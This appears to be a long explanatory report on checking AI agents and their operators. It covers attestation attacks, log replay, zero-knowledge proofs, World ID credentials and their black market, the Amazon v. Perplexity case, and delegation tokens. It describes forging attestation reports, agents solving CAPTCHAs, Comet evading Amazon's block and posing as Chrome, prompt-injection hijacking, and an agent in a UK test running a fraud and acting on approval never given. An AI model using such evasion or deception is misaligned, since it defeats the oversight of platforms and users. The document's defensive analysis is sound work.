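*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most for the shop's agent because it defeated both halves of the check. The researchers extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign reports for unprotected programs. They also passed off an Nvidia report from another computer as their own. An attacker could then show a customer valid reports from both makers while running any model they liked. An earlier study had estimated that equipment for this kind of attack would cost about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

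The weakness is that the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address into the same text, and they can't check whether the data they read back is current. Chip makers accepted these limits so that protected memory could grow from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't change the encryption in existing processors.

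DDRop exploits the lack of a check for old data. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) gave a backdoored virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate program, and the Intel hardware signed the false report. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes the attack as the first of its kind to alter an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading from it. The $159 covers parts but not the work of developing the device, though others can skip most of that work because the team has published its designs.

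In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces updates from December 2025 against another physical attack that AMD also considered out of scope. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reported that Nvidia was preparing a public statement.

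AMD treats software-only attacks differently, because SEV-SNP is meant to withstand a malicious cloud company. Fabricked worked every time in the researchers' tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the flaw's severity at only 5.9 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs administrative privileges, though the cloud company has those on every server it runs.

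Mior came seven months later from some of the same researchers at ETH Zurich. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes it as another way to corrupt the same internal routing system. It exploits a different flaw from Fabricked, so the earlier patch doesn't stop it. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), Mior gave access to protected memory in all 1,000 attempts, and in a second test a malicious virtual machine obtained reports describing a harmless one. The team tested Mior on one processor model and thinks two older generations may also be affected.

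A customer can reject reports from machines with outdated firmware, which limits software attacks once a fix exists. Physical attacks don't show up in these reports. How serious they are depends on who holds the server. SecurityWeek lists rogue employees, law enforcement and tampering during shipping as possible routes for a physical attack on a server in a cloud company's data centre. But if the agent's owner keeps the server at home, the owner, whom the customer wants to check, already has the physical access needed for an attack.

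Each false identity is also cheap. An owner who spends $1,000 on equipment to extract one attestation key can produce 10,000 false reports for ten cents each, not counting the server. The maker can revoke the key, but only after somebody notices the fraud. A platform that counts processors would notice that all 10,000 agents appear to run on the same one.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

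An attacker with a stolen key can also impersonate a particular agent. A web server normally proves its name with a certificate under TLS, the protocol that secures most connections on the web. Some designs for attested connections send the attestation report in place of that certificate. According to *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), this replaces the goals of TLS with those of attestation, so the customer learns which program is answering but no longer learns whose server it is running on.

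An attacker can then divert a connection meant for one company to a compromised machine. The IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, describes the attacker as someone who controls the network and has the attestation key of any one machine in the world, even one outside the company under attack. If there are a million such machines, compromising one endangers connections to all the others.

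According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report more tightly to the connection, and none prevented such attacks. The affected products included the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid ordinary certificate and a valid attestation report are not enough if they come from different endpoints. It proposes tying the report to the state of the current connection while still checking the server's identity separately.

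In Sakurai's solution, the company that manages the servers signs a list of its processors' identifiers. The customer's software first checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the processor is on the list. This took about 5 milliseconds in tests. Even a report forged with a stolen key fails, because the maker's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from, and the attacker's processor isn't on the list. Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their own chips, although AMD's is mainly for cloud companies.

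These lists protect a customer against an outsider with a compromised server, but not against the company that signs the list or an employee who can reach its machines. Cloud customers wanted protected virtual machines so that they wouldn't have to trust the cloud company, but with this solution they still have to trust it to guard the hardware.

### Catching cheats by replaying their logs

PeerReview, which Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel published in 2007, needs no special hardware. It detects a participant that departs from the agreed program by running the program again:

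1. Each participant keeps a log of every message it sends or receives. Each entry has a hash that also covers the one before, h_k = hash(h_(k−1) | entry k), so changing an old entry changes every later hash.
2. The participant signs its latest hash and attaches it to each message it sends. This commits it to everything in the log so far.
3. Several other participants act as its witnesses. They collect the signed hashes and ask for the log. If two signed hashes don't fit into a single log, the participant has kept two versions, and its own signatures prove it.
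4. The witnesses feed the logged inputs to their own copy of the program. If it produces different outputs, the signed log is evidence that anyone can check.

A participant that refuses to hand over its log stays under suspicion, while an honest one can always clear itself. But the witnesses detect fraud only after it happens, so a thief may already have disappeared with the money.

The method also needs at least one honest witness for each participant. If an attacker controls a share f of all names and the system picks w witnesses at random, the chance that they all belong to the attacker is about f^w. With five witnesses, that chance is 0.2% if the attacker controls 30% of the names and 59% if it controls 90%. PeerReview assumes that each participant has a key tied to a unique identifier, so it can't itself stop an attacker from acquiring those names.

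### Proving a computation without repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Software called a zero-knowledge virtual machine can produce such a proof that a particular program, given some inputs that may remain private, produced a particular output. The checker doesn't have to repeat the computation or trust the machine that did it.

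*Binding Agent ID*, a proposal from December 2025, uses these proofs to make an agent's program part of its identity. The agent's identifier, which the owner registers on a blockchain, combines a cryptographic commitment to the program, a hash of the agent's settings and the owner's identifier. Someone who steals the agent's key but runs different code can't produce a valid proof. The agent proves three things in order: that a face matches the owner's stored template, that its settings match the registered version, and that it processed each turn of the conversation correctly. Each new proof also verifies the one before, so nobody can skip or reorder steps.

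The researchers measured a prototype on an ordinary Apple M1 computer.

| Stage | Running the program | Producing the proof | Size of the proof | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's face | 9 ms | 15.00 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Agent's settings | 13 ms | 31.35 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| First turn | 17 ms | 40.14 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Second turn | 19 ms | 37.68 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
| Third turn | 15 ms | 38.29 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

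Producing a proof took about 1,700 to 2,600 times as long as running the program, and a three-turn conversation took almost three minutes in total. Checking the proofs was fast, but they grew by about 250 KB at each stage. This contradicts the paper's appendix, which gives a constant size of 150 to 250 KB regardless of the conversation's length.

These times don't include running a language model, because the agent calls a model on another company's server and the proof covers only the agent's own program. A technique called zkTLS adds proof that the answer came from that server. This prevents the operator from inventing answers, but the company could still have used a different model from the one it advertised. If proving the model's computation had the same overhead, an answer that takes ten seconds to generate would take roughly five to seven hours to prove.

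The face check has a similar limit. The proof covers the comparison between two sets of facial features but not the camera, so it can't show that the owner was present.

### Random choices and long tasks

Language models usually pick each token at random from a weighted list of candidates. This is a problem for PeerReview, which assumes that a program always produces the same output from the same inputs. The operator can log the random numbers so that the witnesses use them too, but the results may still differ because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a machine keeps only three digits, (1,000 − 1,000) + 0.4 gives 0.4, but 1,000 + (−1,000 + 0.4) gives 0 because −999.6 rounds to −1,000. GPUs often change the order of additions depending on how many requests they are handling, and even a tiny difference can change which token is picked.

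If a replay reproduces each token with 99.99% probability, a text of 10,000 tokens would match completely only 37% of the time, and the witnesses would accuse many honest operators. They could instead check that each logged token was reasonably likely. But if a model would accept an offer 40% of the time, a dishonest operator could log an acceptance every time, and no single log would look suspicious.

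Hardware reports and zero-knowledge proofs can handle random choices because they concern one particular run. But the operator can run the program repeatedly and show only the result it likes, and every run would be genuine. If the model accepts an offer 40% of the time, the chance of at least one acceptance in ten runs is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. To prevent this, the customer can supply a random number from which the program must derive all its random choices. The operator could still reword the request and try again unless the customer also fixes the wording.

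Long tasks with many tools add much more work to some of these methods than to others. A hardware report takes the same work for a one-minute task as for one of 34 hours, the length of the agent's run in the UK test. PeerReview's witnesses would have to run the whole 34-hour record through the model again, although checking existing text is faster than generating it. They would also see every email and document the agent had read. A zero-knowledge proof keeps this material private, but at the prototype's rate, a task of 1,000 turns would take more than ten hours to prove and produce a proof of about 250 megabytes.

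None of the methods shows that a tool's output is true. PeerReview can confirm that the agent responded correctly to the web page in its log, and zkTLS can confirm which server sent the page, but an attacker who controls the server can put anything on the page.

### How much trust in the operator remains

All three methods check whether the operator runs the agreed software, which is the first half of honest computation, and each replaces trust in the operator with something else.

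Hardware attestation is most reliable as proof of which program is running when the operator never touches the hardware. If the shop rents its server from a large cloud company that vouches for the processor, the customer has to trust Intel, Nvidia, the cloud company and whoever examined the code, rather than the shop's claims about its software. These parties usually have much less to gain from cheating in one sale than the shop does. A valid report is weaker evidence when an agent runs on its owner's own server, because the owner could have forged it with a few hundred dollars and some skilled work. Such a report may be enough for a $20 purchase but not for a $20,000 one.

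PeerReview requires trust in at least one witness instead of the operator, and works best for the deterministic software around a model, such as a payment program. Zero-knowledge proofs give the strongest guarantee, because they hold even when the operator owns the machine and has opened it up. But their overhead currently makes them practical mainly for short programs, such as one that checks whether a purchase is within a principal's set limit.

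Truthful reporting remains an assumption wherever information comes from outside the attested program. An agent can run exactly the approved code and still pass on its principal's lies. Its owner can also run as many attested copies as they will pay for. *Binding Agent ID* relies on checks of the owner's legal identity to prevent such Sybil attacks, so its protection against them is only as good as those checks.

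## World ID: one credential for each person

A service can enforce a rule of one account per owner only if it can tell owners apart. Most websites have relied on a simpler check, the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. CAPTCHAs no longer reliably show that a visitor is a person, and they were never able to show that two visitors were different people.

### Why CAPTCHAs stopped working

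Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used of these puzzles, asks visitors to pick out pictures of objects such as buses or traffic lights. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) ran free image-recognition models on an ordinary laptop and passed 92.6% of 500 live sessions. They started each session in a fresh browser without a Google account, so they couldn't benefit from a good record with Google. The models solved only 58% of one type of puzzle and 43.5% of the other, but a visitor can try several in one session. With a 58% chance each time, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds about 93% of the time. An earlier attack used a paid model that cost 2.4 cents per puzzle, while this one needed only the laptop.

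General-purpose agents can solve these puzzles too. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. On uncluttered pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% and GPT-5.4 solved 70%. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles in an earlier benchmark, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), although the two puzzle sets differed.

Agents did much worse when the test also examined how they clicked and dragged. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 45% of the time, and Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24% on the same types of puzzle. Checking behaviour still helps, but an agent that passes 45% of the time needs only about two attempts on average to pass. Developers have also released stronger models since.

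Even a puzzle that no software could solve would not limit how many accounts one person can open. A worker who solved one every 15 seconds could open 1,920 accounts in an eight-hour day. Bots already pass puzzles on to paid workers for a fraction of a cent per puzzle, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024).

### The two requirements for a personhood credential

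Adler and colleagues based their alternative on AI systems' inability to turn up in person or break sound cryptography. An issuer could check each applicant once, using a method with an offline step such as a visit or a passport check, and then give them a digital credential that software can't forge.

First, each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and it must expire or need renewal so that stolen and sold credentials eventually stop working. Second, each service must see a different pseudonym for the same person, and the services and the issuer must be unable to link those pseudonyms even if they pool their records.

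In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet regulation. With a limit of one comment per credential, whoever ran the bots would have needed credentials from nearly 18 million people. Limiting each credential to one account also makes bans more effective, because a banned person can't use the same credential to open another account.

Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers so that no single one has too much power, but this can let one person open more than one account. If a platform accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, 100 people could open 500 accounts, enough to break the Byzantine guarantee for a community of 1,000 honest members with one account each.

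### How World ID blocks a second registration

World, formerly called Worldcoin, puts the idea into practice with iris scans. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded it. Adler and Hitzig were also at OpenAI when they published their proposal, though the paper doesn't endorse any particular system. World ID works in five steps:

1. A person visits an Orb, a device that photographs their irises and converts the image into a string of numbers, the iris code. Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World, says that the Orb then deletes its data and that an encrypted copy stays on the person's phone.
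2. A separate service compares the code with those of everyone who has enrolled before, as WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service* explains. If it finds a match, the person can't enrol again.
3. The person's phone holds a private key, s. The system computes a public value from s, called the identity commitment, and adds it to a list on a blockchain, according to developer documentation from Worldcoin.
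4. When a service asks for proof, the phone computes a code for that service, known as a nullifier. In essence, this is n = hash(s | service), where "service" stands for the service's name. The phone also produces a zero-knowledge proof that s belongs to one of the commitments on the list and that n comes from the same s.
5. The service checks the proof and looks for n in its records. If n is already there, this person has registered before.

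The comparison in step 2 has to be extremely accurate. If the system made one false match per million comparisons, a newcomer would falsely match 18 people on average in a database of 18 million, and almost nobody could enrol. To turn away fewer than one honest newcomer in 1,000, it would have to make fewer than about one false match in 18 billion comparisons. According to a copy of World's whitepaper published by WorldDAO, irises are the best way to establish uniqueness on a global scale.

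Suppose Ana has enrolled and wants to join a forum and a shop. The table shows shortened, invented codes.

| Ana's request | Code the service receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First account at the forum | 8f3a | accepted |
| Second account at the forum | 8f3a | refused, because the code is on file |
| First account at the shop | 51c9 | accepted |

Ana can't avoid the refusal by making up a different code, because she couldn't prove that it came from a key on the list. She can't use a new key either, because she would have to enrol a second time to get it onto the list. Each service learns only that its new member is on the list. If the forum and the shop compare their records, they can't connect 8f3a with 51c9, because they would need Ana's private key to compute either code, and it is too long to guess.

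The services could still recognise Ana in other ways, for example if she gives both the same email address. Adler and colleagues note that credentials don't stop ordinary tracking across websites.

The proof can also include a message. WorldDAO suggests using this for voting, with the proposal in place of the service's name and the voter's choice as the message. Ana could then vote only once on each proposal, and nobody could alter her choice without invalidating the proof.

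In April 2026 World replaced a credential tied to one device with an account that a user can recover and open on several devices, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. A user can now have several keys and replace them, so the code has to depend on the account. If it were computed from one key, Ana could change her key and register again. According to Coinlive, separate servers now help generate the codes, and each code can be used only once, which makes it harder to track a user over time.

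### AgentKit and the number of people enrolled

World extended the system to agents in March 2026. Its developer toolkit, AgentKit, lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an agent, as The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports. The agent can then prove that a unique person is behind it. One person can back many agents, according to MEXC's *World Unveils AgentKit for Human-Verified AI Agents with Coinbase Integration* (2026).

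World ID lets a site count people instead of agents. AgentKit works with the payment system x402, and in its free-trial mode each person gets three free uses before payments start. Emelia's *World AgentKit Explained* gives the example of a ticket scalper with 100 agents, who would still get only three free uses in total. On Moltbook, which had about 88 registered agents per owner, the same rule would have cut free trials by almost 99%.

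World has since opened AgentKit to individuals, who can use it with agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. According to Unchained, the user generates an API key and links the agent. Anyone who copies that key may be able to claim the same person's backing. The site would still count all the agents using the key as one person, but that person could be blamed for what those agents did.

About 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That is roughly one person in 460 worldwide. Only about 1.1 million of those who had signed up were in North America. A service that required a World ID would therefore turn away almost all its potential users.

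World is trying to grow through partnerships. Zoom plans to use World ID against impersonation on video calls, DocuSign is testing it for signatures, and Tinder is extending a Japanese trial to the United States. Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that the foundation raised the money in July by selling the project's cryptocurrency tokens, to pay for expansion. In October, World added tools for banks.

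A service that partners with World doesn't necessarily check that each user is a unique person. World offers three levels of verification: a selfie, a government document and an iris scan. Axios notes that each service chooses the level it requires. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI tools could already fake a selfie of someone holding a driving licence. A service that accepts selfies may therefore gain more users but lose much of its protection against fabricated peers.

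### Credentials for sale or rent

World's iris scans can stop someone from enrolling twice, but they can't stop people from giving their credentials to someone else. Before World's public launch in July 2023, buyers in China were already using a black market to obtain World IDs registered by people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, reportedly for $30 or less. In 2024, police in Singapore investigated seven people suspected of trading in World accounts or tokens.

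At $30 per credential, an attacker would pay $15,000 for the 500 fake peers needed to break the Byzantine guarantee for 1,000 honest members. For a community of a million, the attacker would need $15 million to buy 500,000 credentials from as many sellers, any of whom might reveal the purchases. With SybilLimit, if an agent could win each person's trust for $1, attacking a network of the same size would cost only about $50,000.

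World's whitepaper lists recovery, revocation and expiry as safeguards. Recovery makes buying a credential riskier, because the seller may be able to take it back after being paid. It doesn't help much against rental. If a forum checks the credential only at sign-up, an attacker can rent it for a minute and keep the forum account. At $2 per sign-up, 500 accounts would cost $1,000.

Adler and colleagues call businesses of this kind "authentication farms" and expect them to emerge if a service lets people use one credential without limit. If each person is limited to one account, a farm with 500 workers can supply only 500 accounts on any one service. It can still sell another 500 on a second service, because the workers' codes are different there.

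The privacy requirement makes such farms harder to detect. An issuer that saw every use of a credential might notice someone joining 40 services in an hour, but issuers must not be able to see where credentials are used. A service that catches a rented account can ban its holder but can't identify them to other services. Adler and colleagues accept this trade-off because the alternative would be a record of everything a person does online.

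A small fraud needs only a few people's credentials. The agent in the UK test would have had to persuade or trick two people into lending it theirs. That would probably have stopped an agent with no accomplices, but a person running the same fraud could use their own credential and a friend's.

### What happens to the iris data

People cannot replace their eyes the way they can replace a stolen password. The Conversation reported early on that World deleted a scan only if the user chose not to have it stored, and that users had to trust the company either to delete their data or to protect it. The whistleblower Edward Snowden accused the project of "cataloguing eyeballs".

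World has since switched to storing each iris code as secret shares held by different parties, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Worldcoin Foundation Introduces SMPC System, Deletes Old Iris Codes*. In a simplified version, a computer could split the digit 1 into the shares 7, 5 and 9 by picking the first two at random and choosing the third so that the sum, 21, ends in 1. Someone with only one or two of the shares couldn't work out the digit. The parties can use their shares to compare a new code with the stored ones without reassembling any code.

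In a reply quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the company says that three organisations hold the shares, that neither World nor Tools for Humanity is one of them, and that technical barriers and contracts prevent them from accessing or sharing the data. This is safer than a single database, because a thief would have to break into more than one organisation. But the organisations could rebuild the codes if they worked together, so users still have to trust them not to.

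Several regulators have intervened. Kenya suspended World's enrolment in August 2023, and its High Court ordered the company to delete Kenyans' biometric data in May 2025. Spain's data protection agency temporarily banned World from collecting data in March 2024. In January 2025, Brazil's regulator barred World from paying people for iris scans, on the grounds that payment could undermine their free consent. Adler and colleagues note that governments have lifted some of the earlier restrictions.

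Deletion is also hard to prove. Biometric Update reported that Kenyan members of parliament wanted evidence that World had deleted the data. A company can show that a disk is empty, but not that nobody copied the data first. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, recommends cryptographic proofs of deletion and a rule against keeping any data beyond the live check. World could not follow that rule completely, because it needs some record of earlier irises to recognise a person who tries to enrol twice.

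### Exclusion and the power of issuers

The strongest form of World ID, "Proof of Human", still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). World plans to put most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles within about ten minutes of an Orb, but this won't help people elsewhere.

Governments could issue personhood credentials instead, for example to everyone with a tax number. They have already registered most of their citizens, so this would be quicker than scanning everyone's irises. British Columbia, Canada, has such a credential. But many national identity systems have a different purpose. Estonia's identity card, for example, lets people sign contracts online but doesn't hide who is using it.

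Government credentials would leave people out too. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and note that refugees might struggle to get or keep a credential. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to its critics. Adler and colleagues suggest having several issuers and making credentials optional for basic services, so that nobody loses access to everything at once.

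Any issuer could also cheat by adding 10,000 invented people to its list, and all their proofs would be valid. Anyone can count the entries on World's public list, but nobody can tell from them whether each one came from scanning a real person's eyes. An attacker who took control of an Orb might also be able to add invented people, which is one reason INSS recommends regular attempts to break into the devices and independent oversight of where they operate.

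Issuers may have reasons to do this. A company that has sold tokens to investors benefits when it gains users, and Adler and colleagues warn that such tokens can complicate the relationship between issuers and users. A government that runs influence campaigns could issue credentials to invented citizens. A platform that accepted every government's credentials would then help the campaigns it wanted to stop, so it has to decide which issuers to trust. Outside audits would help it decide, but it would still have to trust the auditor.

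### Who is acting after the check

If the issuer is honest and the scans are accurate, an attacker can have at most as many fabricated peers at a service as the number of people it can enrol, pay or deceive, multiplied by the number of accounts each person is allowed. This limit holds whatever software the attacker uses and even if the attacker is dishonest. Better writing or reasoning helps an agent get around it only by making the agent better at recruiting people. World ID is the only defence so far that directly limits how many accounts each person can have.

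But it doesn't show that a person is using the account now. TACEO, a cryptography company that worked on the system, says World scans the iris only at enrolment and doesn't use it in later verifications. Ana could join the forum herself and then let an agent write all her posts. Adler and colleagues concede that a service may struggle to detect this, although activity at all hours might be a sign of it.

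*World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World's banking tools include a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. If a forum required such a check every day, it would take an honest user a few seconds, and an agent could still use the account for the rest of the day. The main effect would be on attackers who rent accounts, because they would have to keep paying for their influence, as Bitcoin miners do. An attacker who paid 500 people $1 per check would spend $500 every day, instead of $1,000 once.

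When an agent attempts an important action, a service can ask for proof that a person approved it. Okta and Vercel, two companies that provide software for websites, are working with World on ways to verify such approval. This check could have stopped an agent that acted on approval its user had never given. It would not show whether the person had read what they were approving, and someone who rents out their credential might approve anything for a fee.

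AgentKit avoids part of the problem by identifying the agent to a site as an agent with a person behind it, not as the person. The site can then hold all of that person's agents to one shared limit. AgentKit doesn't establish whether the person has authorized what the agent is doing.

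## Amazon v. Perplexity: agents that log in as their users

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in agent that can shop inside a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, objecting that the agent did not identify itself. Amazon wanted to know whether the customer or the agent was clicking. Proof that a real person owned each account would not have settled the dispute, because real customers owned the accounts and had asked the agent to use them.

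### How Comet acts as the customer

Comet runs on the customer's own computer. The agent takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on what to do next (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The browser then contacts Amazon in the usual way.

That browser is already logged in. After a customer enters a password, Amazon gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser attaches to later requests so the customer doesn't have to log in for every page. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that an agent with access to all of a user's cookies and passwords is "basically the user" from a website's point of view. The model doesn't need to see the cookies, because the browser sends them automatically.

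Browsers also send websites a line of text with their own name, but Comet's line gave the name of Google Chrome. Amazon complained that the agent was covertly posing as a human customer. A more innocent explanation is that many websites switch off features for unfamiliar browsers, so new browsers often copy an established one. Chrome's own line includes "Mozilla" and "Safari" for similar reasons. Accurate lines would help Amazon identify only the agents of honest developers, because any program can send any text.

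Amazon's other allegations are harder to explain by compatibility. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) wrote that Amazon had asked Perplexity in August 2025 to identify the agent and that Perplexity had refused. Amazon then blocked Comet, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

The block implies that Amazon could recognise at least some versions of Comet. But Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon told the court it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a human user's. Both could be true at different times, because a new version can remove whatever made the previous one recognisable.

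### What the two companies argued

Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves. Kaba argued that Amazon needs this to monitor agents and restrict those that put customers' data at risk. Kaba also cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet through prompt injection. Amazon also objected that the agent might not pick the best price or delivery option. In its legal complaint, Amazon called Comet's visits a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

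Perplexity replied that the customer's permission was enough. "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user," the company wrote, according to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. On this view, the agent may do whatever the customer may do, and Amazon has no more say over it than over the customer's choice of browser. Perplexity also suggested that Amazon had a commercial motive, accusing it of bombarding its customers with advertising. An agent can ignore sponsored products, and Amazon had shown its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, in April 2025.

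The two sides were partly arguing about different permissions. A customer can decide who acts for them, but that doesn't settle whether Amazon must let that party into its store. Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works less well for a browser, since people don't normally ask a shop's permission before choosing one.

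### The rulings so far

Amazon relied on a US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and on a similar Californian law. Under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California issued a preliminary injunction that barred the agent from customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She accepted that customers had given permission but found that their permission did not necessarily amount to authorisation from Amazon, according to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*. Her main precedent was a 2016 case about Power Ventures, a company that logged in to Facebook with passwords its users had shared.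 Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, decided in that case that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if the users consent.

The injunction never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold in March until it could hear Perplexity's appeal. Stockopedia reports that at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. That description would have brought the case close to Power Ventures.

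The Ninth Circuit decided on 4 August that the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Perplexity's servers exchange information with the customer's browser but never communicate directly with Amazon's. Perplexity had not gained access through the agent either, because the law concerns access by people, and the court considered the agent "a tool, not a person". The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason, so the court cancelled the injunction.

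The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation of the CFAA could make customers liable for helping Perplexity break in. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in favour of the accused, a principle known as the rule of lenity.

The decision covers only "access" under these two laws and only the way Comet worked on Amazon's site, so Amazon can still make other claims. In a footnote, the court said that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the footnote in his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) and asks whether Amazon could now sue the customers, since they are the ones accessing its site.

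Amazon asked the court on 18 August to rehear the case, arguing that site owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. None of these rulings decided whether Perplexity had broken Amazon's terms.

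WSGR Data Advisor concludes from the ruling that agent developers should avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit. But an agent that works through the customer's browser is especially hard for a website to distinguish from the customer, so the ruling gives developers a legal reason to choose a design that makes agents harder to identify.

### Amazon's block on Muse

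On 20 September, Amazon also began blocking Muse, the agent that had posed as Matt Robb on Facebook Marketplace. Constantin reports that Amazon objected because Muse did not identify itself and apparently stored customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said that the agent used passwords and payment methods from secure storage, so it could not see them.

If Meta's description is accurate, a malicious web page can't trick Muse into revealing the customer's password, because Muse never receives it. That protects the customer from one kind of theft, but it doesn't help Amazon identify the agent. Once secure storage has logged Muse in, Muse can do whatever the customer could do on the site.

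### Impersonation and delegation in a token

RFC 8693, a standard the IETF published in 2020, describes a way to give the agent access under its own name. A program can exchange one access token for another that names both the user and the agent, so the service can see that the agent is acting for the user. The standard calls this delegation and distinguishes it from impersonation, in which the new token makes the agent indistinguishable from the user.

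Suppose Maria wants an agent to order from an online shop that supports delegation:

1. Maria logs in on the shop's own page and approves limited access for the agent. The agent never receives her password.
2. The agent sends the shop's login server two tokens, one representing Maria and one representing itself.
3. The login server checks both and signs a new token.
4. The agent attaches the new token to its order. The order server verifies the signature and checks that the token is meant for it, is still valid and covers the request.

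The new token could contain the following data:

```
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "aud": "shop-orders",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "shopping-agent-7" },
  "scope": "cart:edit order:create",
  "exp": 1796472600
}
```

The first two fields give the server that issued the token and the server that should accept it. Maria is the subject ("sub") and the agent is the actor ("act"). The scope lets the agent edit the cart and place orders, so the order server would refuse a request to change Maria's address, whatever reason the agent gave. The expiry time is written in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 12:10 UTC on 5 December 2026, so if the login server had issued the token at noon, it would be valid for ten minutes.

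Without the "act" field, this would be an impersonation token, and the shop's records would show only that Maria had placed an order. The field lets the shop limit the agent's orders, investigate complaints about the agent or block it without locking Maria out.

Delegation would give Amazon the information it asked for, but it would not resolve the dispute over control. Amazon would issue the tokens, so it could refuse them to Perplexity and give them to its own shopping agent. An agent that uses the customer's browser session doesn't need the website's cooperation, so it works on almost any site. Perplexity would therefore give up some independence by accepting delegation, unless a law or contract required Amazon to treat agents equally.

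### Four protocols for agents that meet strangers

A delegation token works well when the agent and the service already have a relationship. An agent that visits a new shop or hires an unfamiliar agent must first verify who it is dealing with. Four recent protocols address parts of this problem.

| Protocol | Who signs what | What the receiver checks |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | the agent's operator signs each web request | the signature, using a public key from the operator's directory, and the time limit |
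| Client identification in MCP | usually nobody signs; the developer publishes a description of the client on its own website | that the description matches the client's identifier and lists the address to which the login result will go |
| Signed agent cards in A2A | the agent's provider signs a description of the agent | the signature, and whether the key belongs to the provider |
| Purchase mandates in AP2 | the merchant signs the cart; the user signs the purchase, or limits for later purchases | the signatures, and whether the purchase matches what the user signed |

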